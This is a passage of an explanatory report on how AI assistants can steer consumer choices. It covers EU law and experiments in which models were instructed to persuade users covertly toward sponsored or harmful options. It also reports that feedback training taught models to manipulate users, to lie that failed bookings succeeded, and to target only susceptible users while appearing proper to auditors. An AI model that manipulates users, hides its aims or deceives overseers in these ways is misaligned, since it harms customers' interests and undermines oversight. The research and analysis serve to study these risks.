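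Finally, the decision must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Most of the five cases would fail this test. Choosing Fast over Basic costs an extra $240 a year, which most courts would probably not call significant for most households. The clinic's letter benefits its readers. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller harms than the Act requires, partly because inflicting serious harm in an experiment would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

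Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies even without significant harm. But it covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and a broadband company's own website is not normally one. It also excludes practices covered by EU data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which governs how businesses treat consumers and bans misleading omissions as well as misleading claims, so the directive is more relevant to many one-sided sales pitches.

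On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive. According to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative marketing tactics, which cost consumers about €10.3 billion a year. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that Article 10 would extend a ban much like the one for platforms to every business with an online interface. The ban would cover designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. That wording would not require a regulator to prove intent or significant harm.

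The proposed Digital Fairness Act covers some of the five effects more directly than others. It would ban preselected options that consumers have to reject, such as pre-ticked boxes, and it also addresses misleading price comparisons, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules on misleading omissions would remain, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*. Neither summary mentions decoys or arbitrary anchors, so a regulator would probably have to show that they meet the general test in Article 10. The Commission could also add designs to the list of banned practices without a new law.

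In December 2026 the proposal still had to go through the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, before becoming law. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. It includes clearer rights for people who use AI agents to buy things, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

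## AI systems told to steer a person's choice

An AI system can learn to steer people's choices without using words. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in a simple game. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the imitation's choices towards a target, and tested the adversary on new people.

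In one game, people chose repeatedly between two options, and before each choice an AI adversary decided which options would pay a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, yet people chose its target option about 70% of the time. The adversary placed many of the other option's rewards on turns when people were likely to choose the target and so miss them. People therefore learned from an unrepresentative sample, as customers do when a company picks which reviews to show. Similar adversaries led people to make more errors in a reaction task and changed how they shared money in a trust game.

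A language model needs only an instruction to steer people's choices, whereas the adversary had to be trained on each game first. Companies usually put such instructions in the system prompt, a text that users don't normally see. Most experiments on language models therefore compare one instruction with another, so it is hard to tell which of the model's tactics changed people's choices.

### Sponsored books

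In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested shopping assistants on 2,012 American readers of e-books. Participants each picked one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 with an average price of $7.40. A randomly chosen fifth of the books they saw were sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

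Some participants used a search page, which listed sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the simplest chat version, the model also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and another included an instruction to hide the model's aim.

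| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

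If sponsorship had no influence, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The rate with the search page was not significantly different from that, and the rate with neutral chat was not significantly different from the rate with search. Instructing the chat model to persuade raised the rate 34 percentage points above neutral chat. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so the effect does not seem to depend on one company's product.

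Most people did not notice the bias. Only 22% of those who faced persuasion without a label reported any, though on average 80% of the books these people named were sponsored. When the persuasion was concealed, 15% reported bias.

Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. It is also easier to take a chatbot's word on a cheap novel than on a two-year broadband contract. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, which probably weakened the effect, because a real advertiser would promote books that suit the customer.

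### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

People may agree with a persuasive chatbot without wanting what it recommends. To check this, Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences were not significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had truly convinced people, because those who had agreed without being convinced should have been more likely to take the money.

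The test supports a weaker conclusion. About two-thirds of participants gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar, so most did not strongly want any book they had picked. A chatbot can easily redirect people who care little about the outcome. With around 400 people per group, the test could also miss a difference of about 6 points in either direction.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, by 3 points after neutral chat, and by a non-significant 1 point after search. If about 35% had first passed up the dollar to keep their book, a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds after the disclosure.

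### Labels and warnings

In this experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −12 to +1 percentage points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The label and warning may therefore have helped people discount the chatbot's advice somewhat, but even a 12-point reduction would remove only about a third of the 34 points that persuasion added.

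Salvi and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two versions at the same time, which weakens the comparison. They tested persuasion without the label in January 2026 and with it in February. Nothing suggests that the February participants were more gullible, but a single experiment with both versions would be stronger evidence and could also separate the effect of the label from that of the warning.

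The label may have failed because it showed which product was sponsored but not how the assistant was steering the customer. A customer who reads "Sponsored" beside the Fast plan learns that somebody paid for its position, but not that the assistant described Basic in one dull sentence for the same reason. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Consistent with this explanation, people who had seen the labels were as likely as people who had not to give up their book after the full disclosure.

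The 35.1% detection score for the labelled version is harder to interpret because participants were asked about bias or steering. Some who saw the prominent label may have regarded open promotion as neither, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that most people overlooked the label.

Concealment lowered the share of sponsored choices by about 20 percentage points, but the share was still 14 points higher than with neutral chat. A company that fears complaints might accept fewer sponsored sales to be harder to catch.

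Labels can also change what people think of the chatbot. Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the unlabelled replies more highly. Once they learned about the practice, they described it as manipulative and intrusive. If labelling reduces trust in a company without greatly reducing sales, honest companies have a reason to label advertisements only when the law requires their competitors to do the same.

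*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* instead presents an interface that warns of manipulation in the conversation itself. Such a warning could respond to how an assistant describes the plans, not only to who paid. Its value depends on whether software can recognise the conversations that actually influence people, which existing detectors do poorly.

### Talking down the alternatives

The book conversations give some evidence of how the models persuaded people. Salvi and colleagues defined six ways of promoting a book and five of disparaging one, and used three language models to label every description. They counted a tactic only if all three agreed.

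When not told to hide their aim, the persuasive models praised nearly all the sponsored books. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They also linked sponsored books to the person's stated tastes 65 points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They hedged about the other books 55 points more often, for example by adding a caveat or warning, and described them flatly 42 points more often. The models rarely gave outright false praise.

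The researchers then examined which tactics were associated with success, holding the other tactics constant. The figures below compare conversations where the model used a tactic entirely in the sponsored books' favour with conversations where it treated all the books alike.

| Tactic | Associated rise in sponsored choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging about other books | 20.9 points | 10.9 to 31.0 |
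| Flat descriptions of other books | 18.9 points | 7.7 to 30.0 |
| Linking the sponsored book to the person's tastes | 11.8 points | 3.8 to 19.8 |

Disparagement predicted success better than praise did, but these are associations, not proven effects, because the models' tactics depended on what people wrote. A person's interest in a sponsored book may have led the model to elaborate on it and describe the other books briefly and flatly. If a person resisted, the model may have hedged more, which would make hedging look less effective than it was. Praise showed no significant association with success, perhaps because nearly every conversation included it, leaving few without it for comparison.

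The result for flat descriptions also depends on a subjective judgment, and human labellers agreed less about this tactic than about any other. Still, the models' behaviour helps explain why concealment reduced sales. When the models had to hide their aim, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in hedging from 55 to 38. Differences in tactics accounted statistically for 57% of the difference in sales between open and concealed persuasion.

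A flat description leaves out a book's good points, so it is similar to cherry-picking. Hedging can instead add a true drawback, an exaggerated one or just a doubtful tone. The 11 tactics don't include anchors, defaults or decoys, so the analysis cannot show whether the models used them.

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested, without human shoppers, how models respond when a commercial incentive conflicts with the user's interest, for example when a sponsored product costs more than an equivalent one. Most of the models favoured the company in some of these situations, and some cherry-picked by leaving out prices that made the sponsor look bad. Measuring how such responses affect people's choices requires experiments with human participants.

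### Persuasion about policies, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements. The funds and supplements were fictional.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, received one-sided information and then rated it again. One group read cards. A second group talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group talked to a model with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants could then make a commitment, such as signing a petition, and give up or risk part of their bonus.

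The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among people who initially preferred the fund that the information argued against, 35% of card readers changed sides (odds of about 0.54), compared with 65% of those with the model told to manipulate (odds of about 1.87). The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, or about 3.4, although people with the model were less than twice as likely as card readers to change sides.

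In each cell of the table, the first odds ratio is for the model told to use manipulative tactics and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
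| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Conversation changed beliefs most in finance, and it generally had smaller effects on behaviour than on beliefs. For example, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative model put bonus money into their chosen investment strategy, compared with 52% of people who read the cards. In health, neither model significantly changed behaviour, and the model with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did.

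The low figures for health do not prove that people resist bad health advice. The model was compared with cards that presented health information as reviews from a focus group, and these cards worked unusually well, changing the minds of 46% of the people who had started on the other side. That left the model less room to do better. Participants also found the health conversations repetitive and unhelpful, which the researchers suspect was partly due to the model's safety training.

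Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. People in India were more likely to make commitments about health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their views on those subjects. A test on British customers may therefore not reliably predict how an assistant will affect customers elsewhere.

### More tactics, little more success

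Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use such cues and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. In simulated conversations, where another model played the participant, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model was asked only to help the user decide. A hidden goal therefore seems to make manipulative language more common even without an instruction to manipulate, though simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people.

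The extra cues did not clearly help. In the policy studies, about 49% of people changed sides after talking to the manipulative model and 46% after talking to the other, but the difference was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. These associations have the same weakness as those in the book experiment, since a model may use guilt only after a person has resisted its other arguments. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

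Counting cues is unreliable. The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57% of the time on difficult cases labelled by other people. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large to dismiss, though a single label is weak evidence that a reply was manipulative.

None of the eight cues is an anchor, default, decoy, reference point or selective set of facts. The researchers took the cues from a 2024 framework that covers these techniques, but they prioritized other cues after consulting experts. An assistant could open with a $90 plan, leave out Basic's advantages and still score zero on this measure. The weak link between cues and success therefore provides little evidence about whether those techniques work.

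### Adding named psychological strategies

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested more directly whether giving a model a list of tactics makes it more effective at steering choices. The 233 participants discussed either imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were an unverifiable product, an unnecessarily expensive one, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

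A neutral version of GPT-4o tried to help the participant. A second version had a hidden goal and earned 100 points if the participant chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and points, plus a list of 11 strategies. All three received the participant's personality scores. The table shows how often participants' top-rated option changed for the worse or the better after at least ten turns of conversation.

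| Assistant | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Personal problems: worse | Personal problems: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with the hidden goal. The table uses the figures from the detailed results, where the percentages for all outcomes add up to 100. A change for the worse also includes switching from one harmful option to another.

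The strategies were flattery, promising pleasure, claiming superior knowledge, false urgency, guilt, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment), dismissing concerns, presenting drawbacks as benefits, inventing evidence, diverting attention from drawbacks, and feigning innocence. Adding them gave no clear gain. In people's ratings of the options, the effect appeared larger for purchases and smaller for personal problems, but neither difference was significant.

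The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain from the strategies. For purchases, they lowered the rate of harmful shifts by about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval for the change from roughly −15 to +11. A correct interval would probably be wider, because this calculation treats each person's three related decisions as independent.

Another problem is that the comparison measures the effect of naming tactics to GPT-4o rather than the effect of using them. The model's training data included a great deal about selling, so it may already have used flattery or diversion when given only a goal. Naming the tactics would then add little, even if they were powerful. To measure the effect of flattery, researchers would need to compare a model that flatters with one that does not.

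The large gap between the neutral and manipulative assistants combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice, because the neutral assistant helped people find the good option. The experiment had no group that chose without an assistant, so it cannot separate the two effects. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by preferring a bad tracker.

In the conversations about purchases, 13% of people who talked to the assistant with a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, as did 29% of those who talked to the one with strategies. Nobody said this about the neutral assistant. Even so, most people called the manipulative assistants helpful (87% for the one with a hidden goal and 79% for the one with strategies).

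### Can a model predict who will be swayed?

A company would gain most by steering only the customers who are easiest to steer. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language models could help find them. The researchers collected 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in Britain and the United States about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The model had a harmful hidden goal in some conversations, a beneficial one in others, and none in the rest. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

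The researchers first applied methods from four earlier projects that detect manipulation or rate persuasion. Most of the scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The methods may still identify manipulative language correctly, but a warning system built on them would flag many conversations that changed nobody's mind and miss some that did.

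Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Four models read the conversation and the person's starting rating, then predicted the final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The most accurate model was still wrong by about 14 points on average. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, its error was 20, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average change.

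Adding people's demographic details and personality scores made little difference. The best model's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only one of the four models improved noticeably. The starting rating may account for some of the accuracy, because a person who begins at 95 has much more room to move down than up.

These models made their predictions after reading what each person had written during the conversation, but a seller would need to know whom to target before it began. Belief change is also different from bias, since a person may change their mind because of a good argument. To predict who is prone to anchoring, a model would have to estimate how much the same person's answer would have differed if they had seen a different number first.

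Sabour and colleagues tested whether any of 27 personal characteristics made people easier to steer. Lower self-esteem was significantly related to harmful shifts in decisions about purchases, and one characteristic was significantly related to harmful shifts in decisions about personal problems. Testing 27 characteristics that had no relation to these shifts would produce one or two such results by chance at the usual threshold. Language models can currently estimate roughly how far a conversation has moved someone, but this evidence does not show that they can predict whom an anchor or a decoy will bias.

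### What isolates one of the five effects

None of the persuasion experiments with language models isolates the effect of an anchor, default, decoy, reference point or selection of facts. That would require groups that differ only in the one feature being tested, but the researchers varied the model's instructions and left it free to choose its tactics.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What the result measures |
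|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Instruction to persuade | All the model's tactics together |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Conversation or cards; instruction to use cues | A one-sided conversation; eight cues together |
| Sabour and colleagues | Harmful or helpful goal; list of strategies | The goal; the list as a whole |
| Shen and colleagues | Hidden goal; access to a personal profile | Belief change under different instructions |
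| Dezfouli and colleagues | Timing of rewards in a game | Selective experience, without language |

The neutral chat in the book experiment comes closer. The computer chose the sponsored books at random and the model described them like any others, so their 26.8% share, compared with an expected 20%, is due to their being listed first. Order is part of choice architecture but is not one of the five effects. Pilli and Nallur's experiment did isolate an effect similar to a default by changing which option the chatbot described as already in place, but the chatbot had no goal that conflicted with the user's interest.

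A direct test would be simple to build for broadband. Every assistant would have the same facts and neutral instructions, and a program would insert one fixed difference. To test an anchor, the program would first tell half the customers that a business plan costs $90. To test a decoy, it would include Plus in the list for half of them. To test a default, it would state which plan the assistant will order unless the customer objects. To test a reference point, it would compare the price of Fast with either the price of Basic or a genuine former price. To test cherry-picking, it would change only which true facts customers see.

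The main difficulty is that the conversation continues after the inserted sentence. A customer who reads "$90" may ask about business plans, and the assistant's answer may influence the choice as much as the number did. Researchers could keep the rest of the assistant's text the same for every customer, which would isolate the anchor's effect but make the conversation less natural, or they could let the conversation run and measure the total effect of the opening. Either version is feasible, because two groups of about 400 people, the size that Salvi and colleagues used, would usually be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share choosing Fast.

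## AI systems that steer without being told to

A broadband assistant can steer customers towards the Fast plan without being told to sell it. Its honest estimate of a fair price may act as an anchor, and its summary of the reviews may leave out the complaints. It may also copy the habits of sales pages in its training data, or learn from customers' ratings which replies they prefer. The evidence for these effects varies widely, and little of it comes from people choosing between real products.

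### An honest estimate becomes an anchor

When an assistant says "a fair price for 300 Mbps is about $60", it is giving advice, but the number can also act as an anchor. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far an AI's estimate shifts experts' judgments. They asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

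Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real detection program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues then modelled each final answer as a weighted sum:

final estimate = constant + a × own first estimate + b × AI's estimate

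| Condition | Weight on own estimate (a) | Weight on AI's estimate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |

They read b as a measure of anchoring and conclude that time pressure strengthens it. But giving weight to good advice is not in itself a bias. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of the two is the best guess, which means a weight of 0.5 on each. More generally, the best weight on the AI is

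w = s²(own) / (s²(own) + s²(AI))

where s is the typical size of each error. An AI whose errors are twice as large as the expert's deserves a weight of only 0.2.

By the same formula, the experts may have been right to trust themselves less under time pressure. Without the AI, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points with no time limit and 15.3 points with the countdown. If the AI is about as accurate as an unhurried expert, the best weight on its estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.56 when the expert has to hurry. The weight the experts actually gave it rose by about the same amount, from 0.41 to 0.48.

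On average the advice helped, reducing the typical error to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. But at the 25% threshold that one common genetic test requires, experts followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments, and moved from wrong to right in only 29.

The experiment also lacks a group that judged the images twice without any AI. An expert's second estimate would correlate with the AI's even if the expert never saw it, because both estimate the same true percentage. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the expert's two estimates and the AI's all contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 15. The model above would then give the unseen AI estimate a weight of about 0.42. Experts probably repeat some of their own mistakes, which would lower that figure, but part of the measured 0.44 would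 still appear without any influence from the AI.

A better design would randomly assign some experts to see the AI's estimate raised by 10 points and others to see it lowered by 10. The shift is unrelated to the tissue, so the difference between the groups' average answers, divided by 20, gives the weight experts put on the AI's estimate. Researchers could then compare that weight with the best one. A third group would see a number they were told was random, and any movement of their answers towards it would be anchoring.

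Rosbach and colleagues do report one sign that the experts used some judgment. The AI's estimate still influenced them when it was further from the truth than their own, but less strongly. More experienced experts also relied on the AI less.

The timing of an estimate may matter as well. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, a preprint, gave 289 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Mississippi. Half saw an anchor, then background information, and then gave an estimate. The rest saw the background first and the anchor second. The preprint's anchoring index runs the opposite way from the usual one:

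index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

A score of 0 means the estimate equals the anchor and 1 means it equals the true value, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background and 0.68 when it came after. The preprint reports an effect size of d = 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8, so the figure needs checking.

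That experiment used anchors that were deliberately much too high or too low and did not come from an AI. If the result carries over, an assistant could weaken its own anchor by describing both plans before it mentions a fair price. Direct evidence so far shows that people move towards an AI's honest estimate, but how much of that movement is error is unknown.

### What recommendations and summaries do

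An assistant that writes "I'd choose Fast" has only made a recommendation, but if it also selects Fast on the order form, that option becomes the default.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures, which an AI appeared to have filled in, against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to supply corrections corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes mattered more than age or other demographics, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

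Unlike most earlier studies of defaults, this preregistered experiment varied the effort directly. It also used a task with a correct answer, so accepting a wrong figure was clearly a mistake. It is less informative about purchases, because a paid worker checking ten tables for a stranger has little reason to care about the result, whereas a broadband customer is bound by the contract.

Summaries steer by selecting and rewording. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases, which the team calls a change of framing.

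That figure does not mean that a fifth of the summaries pushed readers towards buying. The detailed results for the Amazon reviews make it possible to add up the changes in each direction:

| Model | Label changed | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

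For three of the models, shifts in the two directions nearly cancel out. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Phi-3-mini made this change far more often than the others, which would hurt sellers. A single toned-down review can still mislead a customer, but a shop that used GPT-3.5 for every product would gain little overall from these shifts.

Alessa and colleagues also looked for summaries that draw more heavily on the start of a text. They split each original into thirds and compared the wording of each third with the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle. If a review opens with praise and mentions a broken hinge later, such a summary could leave out the hinge. But people often put their main point first, so a good summary could also fail this test, and the team had no human summaries for comparison.

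All four models are small or old by 2026 standards. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a later version of the work, which tested six models and reports a 26.5% rate of sentiment changes. In a separate test, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university's article says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms.

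The researchers had picked reviews whose framing had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals made up only 1.4% to 2.2% of the Amazon summaries in the earlier version. If a reversal adds 32 points and happens in 2% of summaries, it adds about 0.6 points to sales across all products. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would buy, but not that the typical summary does.

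A summariser can also favour one side because of how it treats repetition. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. Suppose a broadband provider has 100 reviews, of which 20 are fake and all praise the easy installation. If the 80 genuine reviews are spread over ten subjects, with eight on each, installation becomes the largest theme.

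Amazon may not have wanted this result, although whoever wrote the fake reviews did. Zhai and Ching cannot directly identify fake reviews, so they compare products that are less likely to have them, such as those Amazon sells itself. Those products may differ in other ways. The mechanism is plausible, and a shop could test it by adding known fakes to a set of genuine reviews and comparing summaries of the set with and without them.

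Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies for these distortions, including one that summarises each third of a text separately and then joins the parts. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and some caused new errors.

### Copying the habits of sales pages

Many shop pages contain countdown clocks, crossed-out prices and pre-ticked boxes, so a language model trained on such pages is likely to include them when it writes one. It can also use them more often than the pages it learned from. If 60% of the order forms in its training data preselect the more expensive plan, a model that always writes the most likely continuation will preselect it every time.

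In an early demonstration from 2024, Veronika Krauß and colleagues asked 20 people to build part of an imaginary web shop with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and to revise it for a business goal such as making a sale more likely. Nobody asked for manipulation, but all 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT gave no warnings, and only four participants voiced concerns about the result.

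The experiment shows that a person can get manipulative designs without asking for them. It is weaker evidence that the model was only copying, because even a neutrally worded request to sell more gives the model a goal, and no group requested the same pages without that goal. The pages might have contained fewer tricks if the request had asked for a checkout that customers understand.

DarkBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests chatbots' replies to 660 prompts in six categories. The categories include favouring the developer's products, encouraging the user to keep talking, and "sneaking", in which a model changes a text's meaning while rewording it. Researchers tested 14 models and used other language models to judge the replies. On average, they found the behaviour being tested in 48% of cases, and the rate for sneaking was 79%.

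The researchers wrote the adversarial prompts to bring the behaviour out, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. Sneaking is the category closest to the five effects, since rewording a text can give it a new frame or remove a fact. The benchmark has no category for anchors, defaults or decoys, so a model could pass it and still list a useless third plan beside Fast.

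*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, selects 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots from earlier lists of manipulative designs. One of these is "bad defaults", settings that a company preselects to its own advantage, such as permission to train models on a user's conversations. Another is "selective framing", which means emphasising some information while playing down or omitting the rest.

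Someone at the company usually decides whether a privacy setting is on by default, but a one-sided answer may come from the model's training without anyone having planned it. Joshi and colleagues accept that many patterns arise this second way, but they point out that products differ in which patterns they show and take this as a sign that design choices matter. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies also use different training data.

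The report gives examples but no frequencies, so it can't show how often chatbots frame information selectively. Some of its examples almost certainly come from deliberate design rather than a language model's accidental behavior. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, for instance, the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the way out is small text reading "This was helpful".

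### Rewards that teach steering

Companies adjust a model after its initial training by rewarding some replies over others. The reward may depend on paid raters' scores, customers' thumbs-up, sales or the length of conversations. Training then makes highly rewarded replies more likely, whatever earned the reward, so a model can learn to steer users with a tactic that nobody chose.

A simple scheme shows how this happens. Suppose a broadband company keeps every conversation that ended in a sale of Fast and trains its assistant to imitate them. At first, 5% of conversations happen to open with a high price, such as the $90 business plan. These lead to a sale 50% of the time and the others 40% of the time. Among the conversations that the company keeps, the share with a high opening price is

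(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 6.2%

The assistant imitates these conversations, so about 6.2% of its next batch open with a high price. Each round multiplies the odds of a high opening price by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. After ten rounds the share is about 33%, and after twenty about 82%. The engineers asked only for more sales and may never have noticed the high opening price.

Marcus Williams and colleagues tested this kind of process in 2024 by training language models on approval from simulated users in several realistic settings, including therapy and travel booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. For example, a travel-booking model learned to tell users that failed reservations had succeeded.

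The most worrying result was that even when only 2% of users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with such a user, and would otherwise see only about two. Using a second model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings, but in others the first model learned subtler tactics as a result.

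Simulated users let researchers run such experiments without harming anyone, but the researchers decide how gullible those users are. Real customers might leave a bad rating as soon as they reach the hotel and discover that the booking was false. Feedback is a weaker safeguard when the harm is hard to trace. For example, someone who overpays for broadband by $20 a month may stay satisfied for years.

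A real product provided some confirmation in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had unintentionally made GPT-4o too agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. However, the episode concerned flattery, and nobody measured whether it changed what people bought.

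Experiments on training for sales suggest the same. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Joshi and colleagues cite another experiment from that year, by Liang and colleagues, in which training on human feedback encouraged models to recommend products despite having negative or uncertain information about them. A model that knows about a fault and mentions only the strengths is cherry-picking, so this experiment is the closest link between feedback training and the five effects. There is still no evidence that models learn to use decoys or anchors in this way, although the arithmetic above applies to any tactic that raises the reward.

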